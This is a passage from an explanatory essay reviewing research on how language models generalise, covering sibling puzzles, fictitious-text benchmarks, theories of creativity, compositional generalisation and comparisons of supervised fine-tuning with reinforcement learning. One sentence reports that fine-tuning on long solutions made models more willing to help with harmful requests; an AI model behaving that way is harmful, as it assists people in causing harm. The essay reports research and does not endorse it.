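Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave four versions of this puzzle to many models, at least 30 times each. The highest average scores were 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. Most other models of that time scored below 40%, and some never gave a correct answer.

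The averages hide large differences between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Both versions use only the numbers 1 and 4 and require the same single addition.

To rule out simpler causes, Nezhurina and colleagues asked three easier questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original puzzle, because both require adding Alice to her sisters. Models that had almost always failed on the puzzle mostly got these questions right, with little difference between versions. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but they could not reliably work out the family from the brother's point of view.

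The instructions don't explain the failures either, since the large differences between versions remained whether the researchers encouraged the model to think carefully or told it to give only the answer. But the versions differ in more than their numbers. Two mention the brothers first and two mention the sisters first. GPT-4 did best on a version that mentions the brothers first and worst on one that mentions the sisters first, so word order may have played a part. Neither the order nor the numbers would affect a solver with the right rule, so the failure is real, but the experiment doesn't show what triggered it.

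People may also get this puzzle wrong, because it is easy to forget to count Alice. Nezhurina and colleagues consider it easy for adults and arguably for children. Even if they are too optimistic, carelessness alone would not explain why a model is almost always right about one family and almost always wrong about another.

#### Training on the puzzle

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, answered nearly all versions of the original puzzle correctly but did much worse on a variant with two named children. In one version of this variant, Alice has three sisters, her brother Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is again seven, Bob's six brothers plus Bob himself.

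Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle was in Claude's training data. They had published it only in May 2024, which left little time for it to be included, although similar puzzles may have existed earlier. Anthropic's training data are not public, so nobody outside the company can check.

An experiment with an open model shows that such training could produce this pattern. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion weights, originally solved almost none of the puzzles. After researchers fine-tuned it on many examples of the original puzzle, mixed with general instructions, it solved most versions nearly every time and also succeeded when Bob replaced Alice. But it still did poorly on the variant with both Alice and Bob.

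This result is more useful for the argument about supervised learning than the scores of commercial models, because we know what the researchers added to the training. The model learned a rule from the examples that also worked with a different name, so it had not just stored complete questions with their answers. But the rule did not cover a family described from two sides. The examples did not require the model to handle such families, so the rule was probably a shortcut.

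#### Models trained to reason

Models that write longer chains of thought did better, but many of them still had large differences between versions. To reduce the risk that the models had trained on the puzzle, Nezhurina and colleagues replaced the family with a group of friends in which everyone knows everyone else. They compared the results with MATH-500, a set of advanced school mathematics problems:

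| Model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The first and last of these models, which had the best and worst results in the table, learned to reason only by supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought from other models. DeepSeek-R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, but this did not remove the problem.

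OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the friends puzzle and two harder ones, with only small differences between versions. The newest of the main models in this study, o3-mini, is from January 2025. Since two of OpenAI's models from that period already came close to avoiding the problem, current models may no longer have it. A high score on difficult problems still does not guarantee a high score on easy ones, and a test with only one version of each question can fail to reveal this.

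### True stories and invented ones

Models may also do worse when a prompt contradicts what they learned in training, or describes people and places that were not in the training data. An early study of this problem, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, used *counterfactual tasks*, which keep a familiar procedure but change one of the usual assumptions.

Adding in base 9 is an example of an unfamiliar task. In 45 + 36, the last digits add up to eleven, which is one nine and two units, so the answer ends in 2 and the 1 is carried. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 82. Someone who falls back on ordinary arithmetic will answer 81. Nezhurina and colleagues list Wu's study among several in which the reasoning of language models broke down. But a wrong answer in base 9 is hard to interpret, because most people would also find base 9 harder than base 10.

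In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found a better way to keep the difficulty constant. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing the names, dates and numbers.

Rules kept the new texts coherent. If a text mentions fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in the same order, and numbers must stay within a plausible range, so a person's age can't be 800. The researchers also searched the web and Wikipedia to check that the invented names did not belong to anything real. Since the model receives the text along with the question, it needs no outside knowledge for either the original or the new texts.

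The researchers tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several open models. All nine did significantly worse on the fictitious texts when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. For example, accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and by 8.1 points for Olmo 3 7B Think.

The largest drop for a single type of question was 15.7 points, for Olmo 3 7B Instruct on questions that needed inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. Drops in arithmetic were smaller, and the six models with significant ones fell by between 4.7 and 7.2 points. Tighidet and colleagues think this may be because models get a lot of practice with arithmetic in training.

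Familiarity with a subject seems to help models in some less direct way than letting them recall the answer, perhaps by making it easier to keep track of who is who. If models recognised the subject and gave the answer they remembered, their wrong answers about the fictitious texts would often be the true answers from the real ones. Tighidet and colleagues found that this rarely happened.

The models may have become worse at finding information in the text rather than at reasoning about it. Some of the questions only require finding an answer that the text states directly. Olmo 3 7B Think lost 9.3 points on these, more than on the reasoning questions, and GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points on both kinds. If a model has trouble finding an invented name in a text, it will also do worse on questions that require reasoning about that name, even if its reasoning is unchanged.

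Both texts have the same structure and the questions require the same operations, so the pairing rules out most other differences in difficulty, but a few remain. Invented names may take up more tokens than well-known ones, and the new numbers may be slightly harder to calculate with. People would probably also do a little better on a text about the Apollo programme than on one about an invented space project, and without human scores we can't tell whether their advantage would be smaller than 7 or 8 points.

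The drops are also much smaller than those in chess or on the longest routes. A model that scores 7 points lower on invented material still correctly answers most of the questions it would have gotten right about real material. Familiarity with a subject helps these models, but they can answer questions about a text without it.

### Do the answers show any doubt?

These failures are more of a problem because models often give no warning that an input is unfamiliar. The clearest evidence comes from the Alice puzzles, where Nezhurina and colleagues report that models frequently defended wrong answers confidently and with plausible explanations. Repeating the question did not expose the errors either. On the versions that a model usually got wrong, its most common answer was a particular wrong number, so a majority vote would have selected that number.

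Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, found something similar in newer models. They asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 graded each answer by extracting its causal links and judging whether the text supported them, and by scoring the whole answer against a list of requirements for that question. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1%. Fluent answers often skipped causal steps or drifted from the assumption in the question.

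These scores don't show that unfamiliarity caused the gaps, because the study has no matching questions about real events. Explanations of real events may have just as many gaps. The judge may also have favored the top-ranked model, since both are from OpenAI.

The other experiments offer limited evidence about confidence. The chess prompt required a move, and any other response counted as a failure, so a model could not decline without failing. The route models could write only directions. *MemoReason*, however, includes questions that the text doesn't answer, where the right response is to say so. If unfamiliar material made models more likely to answer without evidence, they should have scored lower on these questions when the text was fictitious. On the unanswerable questions that required reasoning, Olmo 3 7B Think scored 5.5 points lower with fictitious text, but Olmo 3 7B Instruct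 scored 4.2 points higher, and GPT-OSS-20B's score hardly changed.

In the chess study, GPT-5's answers showed no sign of trouble, but its reasoning grew longer as the positions became less familiar. At moderate effort, it used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position, 11,800 on a near one and 17,000 on a random one. A user who saw these numbers could have guessed which moves to distrust. But a model may also write more because a problem is hard, and the random positions were probably both harder and less familiar. Long reasoning is therefore a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't show whether the input was unlike the training data.

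## What counts as creative, and how models score

Few people would call it creative when a model names a legal move on a random chessboard, even though the correct answer was not in its training data. *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. "Ideas" here includes theories, jokes and jet engines, and "valuable" can mean useful, beautiful or just interesting. Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004) also requires the idea to be surprising. Sutton's joke about the paper whose good parts aren't novel also uses the two main criteria of novelty and value.

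Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone mending a frayed sleeve, the idea is psychologically creative but not historically creative, because Shakespeare had it first.

The small network that learned to add with angles found a method that was new to it but not to mathematicians. Sutton's complaint about science concerns ideas that are new to everyone. These two kinds of novelty overlap more for a large language model than for a child, because the model has trained on much of what people have published. An idea absent from its data has a fair chance of being new to everyone, but its absence is hard to confirm because the data may contain the same idea in different words.

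### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Cartesian geometry, for example, joins geometry to algebra. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes it as a systematic way to translate geometrical problems into equations. One can find where the line y = x + 1 meets a circle of radius 5 around the origin, without drawing either, by substituting x + 1 for y in x² + y² = 25. This simplifies to x² + x − 12 = 0, so x is 3 or −4.

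*Exploratory* creativity means searching for what is possible within an accepted set of rules. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy gives the classification of finite simple groups as an example in *The Types of Creativity*. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the six ways to turn or flip an equilateral triangle so that it fits back onto itself. Four axioms define all groups, but mathematicians needed about 150 years to find all the finite simple ones, from which they can build every other finite group.

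*Transformational* creativity changes the rules. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro and Black, 2025) gives the discovery of non-Euclidean geometry as one example. Euclid assumed that through a point not on a given line, there is exactly one line parallel to it. In hyperbolic geometry there are many such lines, and the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, which is impossible under Euclid's rules.

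The boundaries between the kinds are vague. Boden concedes that even a trivial change of rules allows something that was impossible before, so people have to judge whether a change is deep enough to count as a transformation. She also warns against looking down on the other two kinds, since most of what professional scientists and artists do is exploration.

In 2009 Boden thought that combining ideas would be the hardest of the three for computers, although it is the easiest for people. A program can pair ideas endlessly, but it needs a great deal of knowledge about the world to pick out the worthwhile pairs. JAPE, one of the best programs of the time, used fixed templates and a network of over 30,000 word entries to make riddles like "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Language models have since acquired much of the background knowledge Boden found missing, and critics now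 tend to say that combining ideas is all these models can do.

### Whether the process matters

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) summarises two essays in which the psychologist Mark Runco adds authenticity and intent to novelty and value as requirements for creativity. A creator is authentic if the work expresses the creator's own beliefs, desires and motives, and has intent if the reason for doing the work comes from the creator itself. Runco accepts that AI systems have produced new and effective things, but calls this "pseudo-creativity" because the systems don't find their own problems or care about solving them.

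One objection is that this judges the process and not the result. Jeremy Budd, a mathematician, and Tim Scarfe, who runs the channel Machine Learning Street Talk, point out that an aeroplane doesn't fly like an albatross, but nobody calls it pseudo-flying. They also argue that creativity doesn't require intent. The engineer Percy Spencer invented the microwave oven without setting out to, after a chocolate bar melted in his pocket near a radar set and he realised that microwaves could heat food.

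They do keep one requirement about the process: the idea must originate in the creator's understanding. A monkey at a typewriter could produce *Hamlet* by chance, but it would produce nonsense the next day. The requirement is sensible, and researchers can test it without settling what understanding is, because a process that succeeds by luck won't keep succeeding over many attempts. Runco's criteria are harder to test. People choose a supervised learner's targets, so it fails on intent whatever it produces, and no experiment could change that. His criteria may matter for poetry, where readers care who is speaking, but a correct proof is equally useful whether or not its creator meets them.

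### The case that models are derivative

Budd and Scarfe call work derivative if its maker pieces together existing material with little understanding. A forger, for example, may copy the *Mona Lisa* perfectly but be hopeless at painting a new portrait. They argue that most of what language models do is derivative.

One concerns the training objective. A generative model would reach the lowest possible loss by reproducing its training data perfectly, so, they argue, it makes something new only when it fails to do that. They compare it to a person who tries to write out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory, makes mistakes, and so technically produces a new novel.

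This is correct about the training text, but a perfect score there doesn't determine how a model responds to new prompts, just as Marcus's four even numbers didn't determine the output for 7. The network that adds with angles is a counterexample because it matched every training target and also got new pairs right.

The best evidence in the essay comes from Picbreeder, a website Kenneth Stanley started in 2007 where visitors bred pictures. The site showed several variants of an image, a visitor chose one as the parent of the next generation, and other visitors could continue from the result. A small neural network drew each picture. In the network for a famous picture of a skull, changing one number opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. Stanley and his colleagues later trained the same kind of network by gradient descent to copy a finished picture. The copy looked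 almost the same, but no single number in its network controlled a feature so neatly.

Stanley's explanation is that visitors settled on a symmetrical shape long before anyone thought of a skull, and everything they bred afterwards kept the symmetry. Budd and Scarfe conclude that a learner needs to understand how an idea came about before it can extend it, and that training on finished works doesn't teach this. The experiment gives their conclusion only limited support, because a network that has to draw only one picture gains little from having a separate part for the mouth. Gradient descent did produce an orderly method in the addition network, which had thousands of sums to fit.

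The Creativity Index measures how easily a program can rebuild a text from snippets found in a large collection of writing. Professional writers and historical figures scored better than ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The index measures only how original the wording is, so a new theorem stated in standard phrases would score badly. Training on human preferences lowered the models' scores considerably, so imitation is probably not the only reason chatbots sound alike.

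For reasoning models, Budd and Scarfe rely on ConceptARC, a set of picture puzzles that each follow a simple rule. The best of four models from 2025 solved 77.7% of them, compared with 73% for people. But when the researchers asked for the rule in words, the models' correct answers rested on an unintended rule more often than people's did. These unintended rules were shortcuts in the sense used earlier, and the models' use of them is a good reason not to infer understanding from a score. Later results have weakened the essay's claim that such models had taught mathematicians nothing profound (see "Results on new puzzles and open mathematical problems").

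Psychologists' tests of creativity give mixed results. In a 2024 study that Budd and Scarfe describe, GPT-4 did better than people at thinking of unusual uses for an object, imagining the consequences of odd events, and listing unrelated nouns. Scores on these tests depend more on variety than on usefulness. On MacGyver, a set of practical problems such as heating a pizza in a hotel room with an iron, foil and a hairdryer, human judges rated people's solutions above those of all seven models, although GPT-4 came close.

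### Boden's three kinds as mathematics problems

Mathematics problems have definite answers, so scoring them avoids the disagreements judges have over jokes and pizzas. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues wrote 40 templates from which a program can generate problems, and used them to build a test for each of Boden's three kinds of creativity. Each test trains a model on one type of problem and then has it solve another.

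| Kind | Practice problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Count the rectangles whose sides lie on the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
| Combining | Find the highest common factor of 21385 and 2961; separately, find the real roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| Transforming | How many five-letter words can you make from three c's, two a's and two t's? | How many n-letter words can you make from n − 1 each of a, b and c? |

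The combining problem needs both practised skills. The polynomials factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is their common factor, x² + 1.

For the five-letter words, one can count case by case. 40 words have three c's, 60 have two and 30 have one, for a total of 130. This takes too long when the length is n. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ strings of length n over the three letters and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

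Sun and colleagues first tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini without further training. All four did very well on the simplest versions of the problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero as the problems became more complex. DeepSeek-R1 often found the right answer early, then used many more tokens checking it and sometimes abandoned it. Some errors came from skipping tedious calculations. These failures resemble those on long routes and have more to do with the amount of work than with creativity.

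The researchers then trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 practice problems at a time.

- **Exploring** improved most. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the practised levels and reached 83% at harder ones. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 percentage points. For highest common factors, accuracy at the hardest level stayed at 3% even when the model had practised all the levels below it.
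- **Combining** hardly improved. Practice raised accuracy on one of the separate skills, rotating polygons, from 13% to 69%, but problems that needed two skills at once typically gained less than 6 points. Some closely related pairs of skills gained between 7.5 and 15.
- **Transforming** did not improve. Accuracy after training was often 0%. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but only because the old method still worked on some of the easier problems. In another, about the rank of matrices, the model had started at 70% and lost 30 points.

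The last result suggests that practice can entrench a method. But the problems require only a mild version of what Boden meant by transformation. Subtracting the unwanted cases is a standard technique, so the model had to switch from one known method to another rather than invent a new kind of mathematics.

This training used rewards, so the results are evidence about a small reward-trained model, not about what supervised learning can do. They are also evidence against the idea that adding a reward is enough to make a model creative. But a thousand narrow problems may be too few, and the models are from early 2025 or before.

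### New combinations of known parts

The ability to combine known parts is called *compositional generalisation* and has its own research tradition. Someone who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns the verb "jump" can follow the instruction "jump twice" without having heard it before. In their 2018 paper *Generalization without Systematicity*, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, for this ability. The networks could handle new inputs, but not in the systematic way that people do.

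Newer models can have the same problem. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) reviews work on models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements, and reports that they can still perform poorly on tasks that combine skills they learned separately.

Recent experiments give a fairly clear idea of what helps models handle new combinations, and one factor is how many different combinations they were trained on. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on some of the possible combinations of two skills and tested them on the rest. Covering more combinations helped more than adding images of the same ones. With 1,000 images, for example, 20 images each of 50 combinations should work better than 100 images each of 10. Variety helped Tong and colleagues' route models in the same way.

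The training objective also matters. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) found on several benchmarks that supervised fine-tuning made models rely too heavily on combinations that were common in training. Reinforcement learning that scored only the finished output did better on new combinations, especially complex ones. The supervised loss scores each token separately, so a model can lower it a good deal by getting the common pieces right, even if the whole output is wrong.

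Practice at combining skills seems to matter most. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models trained on tasks that combined several skills coped well when the structure of the problems changed, for example when a search tree became more lopsided. They improved only modestly on tasks that needed a skill they had never practised, such as working in several dimensions.

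This probably explains part of the poor result in *OMEGA*, where the model practised each skill alone and never saw two of them together. A model appears to need examples of combining to learn how to do it, and can then combine other parts it knows. Some robotics researchers use this by having a system attempt new combinations and keeping the successful attempts as training examples. This method follows the variation, evaluation and retention that Sutton recommends, with supervised learning as the last step.

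### A minimal test of wordplay

It is hard to tell whether a model trained on much of the internet has invented a pun or remembered it. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by designing tasks so small that they knew every good answer.

The task is based on riddles such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Shoes and spies have little in common except that both lead to "sneakers", and whoever makes up the riddle has to have the punchline in mind before writing the question. In the artificial version, meaningless symbols replace the words. Each "parent" symbol has a set of "children", and the training data consist of triplets with two children followed by the parent they share. The data include no full list of parents and their children, so the model has to infer these relationships from the triplets and then produce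 new triplets.

Nagarajan and colleagues score a model by the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from each other. Suppose a model produces 1,000 triplets, of which 700 are valid. If 400 of those appear in the training data and another 100 are repeats, 200 remain, so the score is 0.2.

Next-token training does badly here because of the order of the symbols. The parent comes after both children, so the model can predict it by looking up which parent they share. Once the model has learned this shortcut, training no longer pushes it to choose a parent in advance, and it must learn directly which second child can follow which first child. With 100 parents of 50 children each, there are almost 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings but only 5,000 links between parents and children. A model that chose the parent first would need only the links.

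The remedy is to train the model to predict several tokens at once. In *teacherless* training, it has to predict the whole triplet without seeing any of the correct symbols, so it can't use the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model with 2 billion weights on a mixture of this and ordinary next-token training. Its score on the sibling task and a similar one rose almost fivefold, mainly because it copied fewer training examples. Diffusion models, which fill in all the tokens over several rounds, also scored up to five times higher than models trained on next-token prediction. For small transformers of about 86 million weights, teacherless training helped much less or not at all.

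They also got variety by putting a meaningless random string, or *seed*, in front of each training example and giving the model new seeds at test time. The model then produced varied and original triplets even when it always chose the most probable token. Without seeds, the Gemma model produced almost nothing new at the ordinary sampling settings. The researchers don't fully understand why seeds help. One guess is that a seed lets the model settle on one idea at the start, when it would otherwise have to keep many possible ideas open at every token.

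Both remedies are still supervised learning, which matters for Sutton's argument. The model trains on given targets, without reward or search, yet its output becomes more original. The weakness therefore comes from one way of learning from examples. The seeds also complicate the premise that novelty comes from random sampling, because the model uses what it has learned to turn a random seed into a valid triplet.

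The tasks are tiny, and the new triplets follow exactly the same pattern as the old ones. "Valuable" here means only that a triplet obeys the rule. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap between the methods to shrink with more training data. When they tried multi-token training on summaries of news articles, the larger models' summaries became only slightly more varied.

### Scientists rate hypotheses from models

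Someone has to judge the ideas in real science, and the best-informed judges are people who work on the same question. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A model extracted the puzzle behind each paper, its factual background and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers discarded background that gave away those hypotheses, then asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses for the same puzzles.

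They sent each author five of these hypotheses about the author's own paper. The authors rated how novel and how feasible each one was, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would be to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, which produced 25,139 sets of ratings.

Bao and colleagues measured how varied hypotheses were by converting each one into numbers that represent its meaning and calculating how far apart the results were. Models without a chain of thought tended to propose similar hypotheses. The seven reasoning models proposed more varied ones, with about the same spread as those of the human authors. This method doesn't measure quality, and reasoning models have usually had reward training as well, so their variety may not come from supervised learning alone.

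All the models had trouble proposing *null hypotheses*, which predict that an expected effect is absent, for example that a popular drug doesn't shorten an illness. Only 0.8% of the papers proposed one, and every model proposed them much less often than that. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper proposed a null hypothesis, none of the 26 models did. Giving the models the paper's introduction or letting them search the web did not close the gap.

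Bao and colleagues suspect that models propose fewer null hypotheses than scientists do because of their training data, since far more positive findings are published than negative ones. Models that had only been pretrained did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than chatbots, which suggests that later training is not the main cause. If the training data is the cause, this is a good example of what Sutton fears from imitation: rare but valuable moves becoming even rarer. However, the comparison is not quite fair to the models. The scientists often had preliminary results when they wrote down their hypotheses, and someone who has already failed to find an effect can more easily predict its absence.

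#### What the raters prefer

The scientists' ratings depend on their taste as well as on the ideas. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, although they rated these as less novel. An extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 points more willingness, and an extra point for novelty with 0.12. A hypothesis rated two points higher for novelty but one point lower for probability would therefore get a slightly lower willingness rating (0.24 − 0.31 = −0.07). Giving probability more weight may be a sensible way to spend a research budget, but it penalises the surprising ideas that Boden's definition favours.

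Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the models' hypotheses, even though they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. All the participants knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so it is unclear how much of this reluctance was about the source. They rated no human hypotheses, so the survey also cannot show whether the models' were better or worse.

A scientist's opinion of an idea can also change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same idea repeatedly alongside ideas from AI. The researchers' ratings of that idea's overall quality were only moderately consistent, so a small difference between two models' average ratings means little.

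Using language models as judges does not solve the problem. In Bao and colleagues' study, the language models' ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists' (0.35 at best), because the models placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. They also rated ideas from models higher. On a scale from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' hypotheses 4.36. DeepSeek-R1's averages were 7.30 and 6.20.

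Training a judge on the scientists' ratings worked better. Bao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion weights, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. It was right 69% of the time for novelty in biology, while the best ready-made reward models were close to chance (50%). Reviewers of conference papers agree with each other about 61% of the time, though on the different task of comparing whole papers by different authors.

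Like other reward models, this judge learned from examples to rate ideas it had not seen. But it learned to predict what scientists currently think of an idea, and its training data did not include information on which hypotheses turned out to be true.

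## What reward, search and continued learning add

Bao and colleagues trained a judge on scientists' ratings, whereas a program that checks answers scores an attempt by whether it worked. Sutton argues that supervised learning lacks this kind of evaluation. If he is right, a model trained on scored attempts should handle changes that cause a model trained on examples to fail, and better examples should not eliminate the difference.

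### A card game with new rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks. One was a card game in which the model had to use each of four cards once in a calculation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the researchers stated the new values in the prompt. With a 2, a 3, a 4 and a king, the model could answer 3 × 10 − 4 − 2 under the training rule and (13 − 3) × 2 + 4 under the test rule.

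In a navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. In training it chose between compass directions such as "northeast", and in the test it chose between turns such as "slightly left".

The researchers first fine-tuned a model with 11 billion weights on each task. They then continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing for each.

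| Test under the new rule | Starting point | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures are percentages of games solved, and the navigation figures are percentages of individual moves that were correct. Reinforcement learning also did better than fine-tuning when only the images changed. It raised the score of a model trained on routes in New York from 16.7% to 77.8% on routes in other cities, while more fine-tuning lowered the score to 11.1%.

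The contrast is large in navigation, but in the card game even the reward-trained model failed on about 85% of the hands. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning on examples in the card game, every reinforcement learning run failed, because the model gave rambling answers that the checking program couldn't score. Reinforcement learning also couldn't fix a model that had been fine-tuned too much on the old rule.

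During reinforcement learning, the model had the advantage of feedback as well as reward, because a checking program commented on each answer and the model could try again. Training raised success under the new card rule by 6.0 percentage points with up to ten checks per game, but by only 0.5 points with a single check and the same amount of computing. Sutton would expect feedback to matter this much, but its influence means that the experiment does not isolate the effect of the training method.

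### Fine-tuning on better examples

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A fine-tuned Qwen model gave its moves as "up", "down", "left" and "right", and solved 98% of ordinary puzzles. When prompted to write 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, it solved none.

The researchers then left the new instructions in the prompt but scored the answers by the old words, and the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new instructions. The instructions had been identical in every training example, and training doesn't teach a model to use a part of the input that never changes. Marcus's network failed on odd numbers for a similar reason.

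The remedy was to vary the instructions. In each training example, Lin and colleagues replaced the four moves with random words and explained them in the prompt. They also tried examples with a chain of thought:

| Training of the Qwen model | Ordinary puzzles | Moves named 1 to 4 | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed instructions | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers only, varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 9% |
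| Chain of thought, varied instructions | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varied instructions fixed the problem with renamed moves but not with harder puzzles, where written reasoning helped most. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing because some of those runs went badly. A Llama model trained with reward solved only 43% of even the ordinary puzzles. In the card game, that model still scored higher with reward training on five-card hands, 37% to 23%.

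*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) attributes the failures in Chu and colleagues' study to the objective of supervised fine-tuning rather than to the data. This is hard to reconcile with the second row of the table, because Lin and colleagues kept the objective and changed only the instructions.

The objective may still contribute. When the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is −(1/p) times the gradient of p. The factor 1/p is 2 when p is 0.5 but 100 when p is 0.01, so a few improbable tokens can dominate an update. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) multiply each token's loss by its probability, which cancels the factor. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* cites one of their results, in which ordinary fine-tuning lowered a model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, from 6.7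 to 2.5, while the changed loss raised it to 8.6.

Some experiments may also have stopped too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written solutions. After one pass through the data, the model improved a lot in mathematics but little or not at all elsewhere. Over eight passes, scores in several other fields first fell and then recovered. From before fine-tuning to the end, its score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 44% to 63%, and its programming score from 38% to 55%.

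Training on solutions to a simple number game raised the science score to 53%, although the solutions contained no science. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model picked up habits such as checking a result and backtracking after a mistake. Training on poor solutions lowered the score to 38%. Weaker models mostly learned to write at length. Training on the long solutions also made models more willing to help with harmful requests.

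#### How many attempts each method sees

Hou, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) that earlier comparisons were unequal, because reinforcement learning typically generates several attempts at every problem while fine-tuning gets one finished solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B only on mathematics and tested it on twelve kinds of reasoning outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8.

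Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had found, did almost as well. It did equally well when the researchers added about 98,000 wrong solutions to match the total number of attempts in reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the best mixture, with 90% of solutions from the reward-trained model and 10% from a stronger model, did better than reinforcement learning.

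Wrong solutions made up about 71% of the data, so it is odd that they helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of them contain correct intermediate steps. Larger datasets also included more of the rare solution methods, which the models then used more often on other tasks.

These replies show that supervised fine-tuning doesn't inevitably lead to memorisation. They are weaker evidence that a model can learn from examples without evaluation, because evaluation usually came before the fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues took their chains of thought from a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks and discarded the wrong ones. Ren and colleagues also kept only solutions with correct answers. A supervised learner can evidently learn from examples what another model learned through reward. The varied instructions are the best example of an improvement that didn't depend on a reward-trained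 model, since an ordinary search program produced the moves in that training data.

### Counting a success in many attempts

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. If a model attempts a problem eight times and fails every time, all the attempts get the same score, so comparing them gives no direction for the update. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 8% of the time. At a success rate of 0.01%, this falls to 0.08%. Reward training could plausibly, therefore, make existing abilities more reliable without creating new ones.

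Researchers study this with a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

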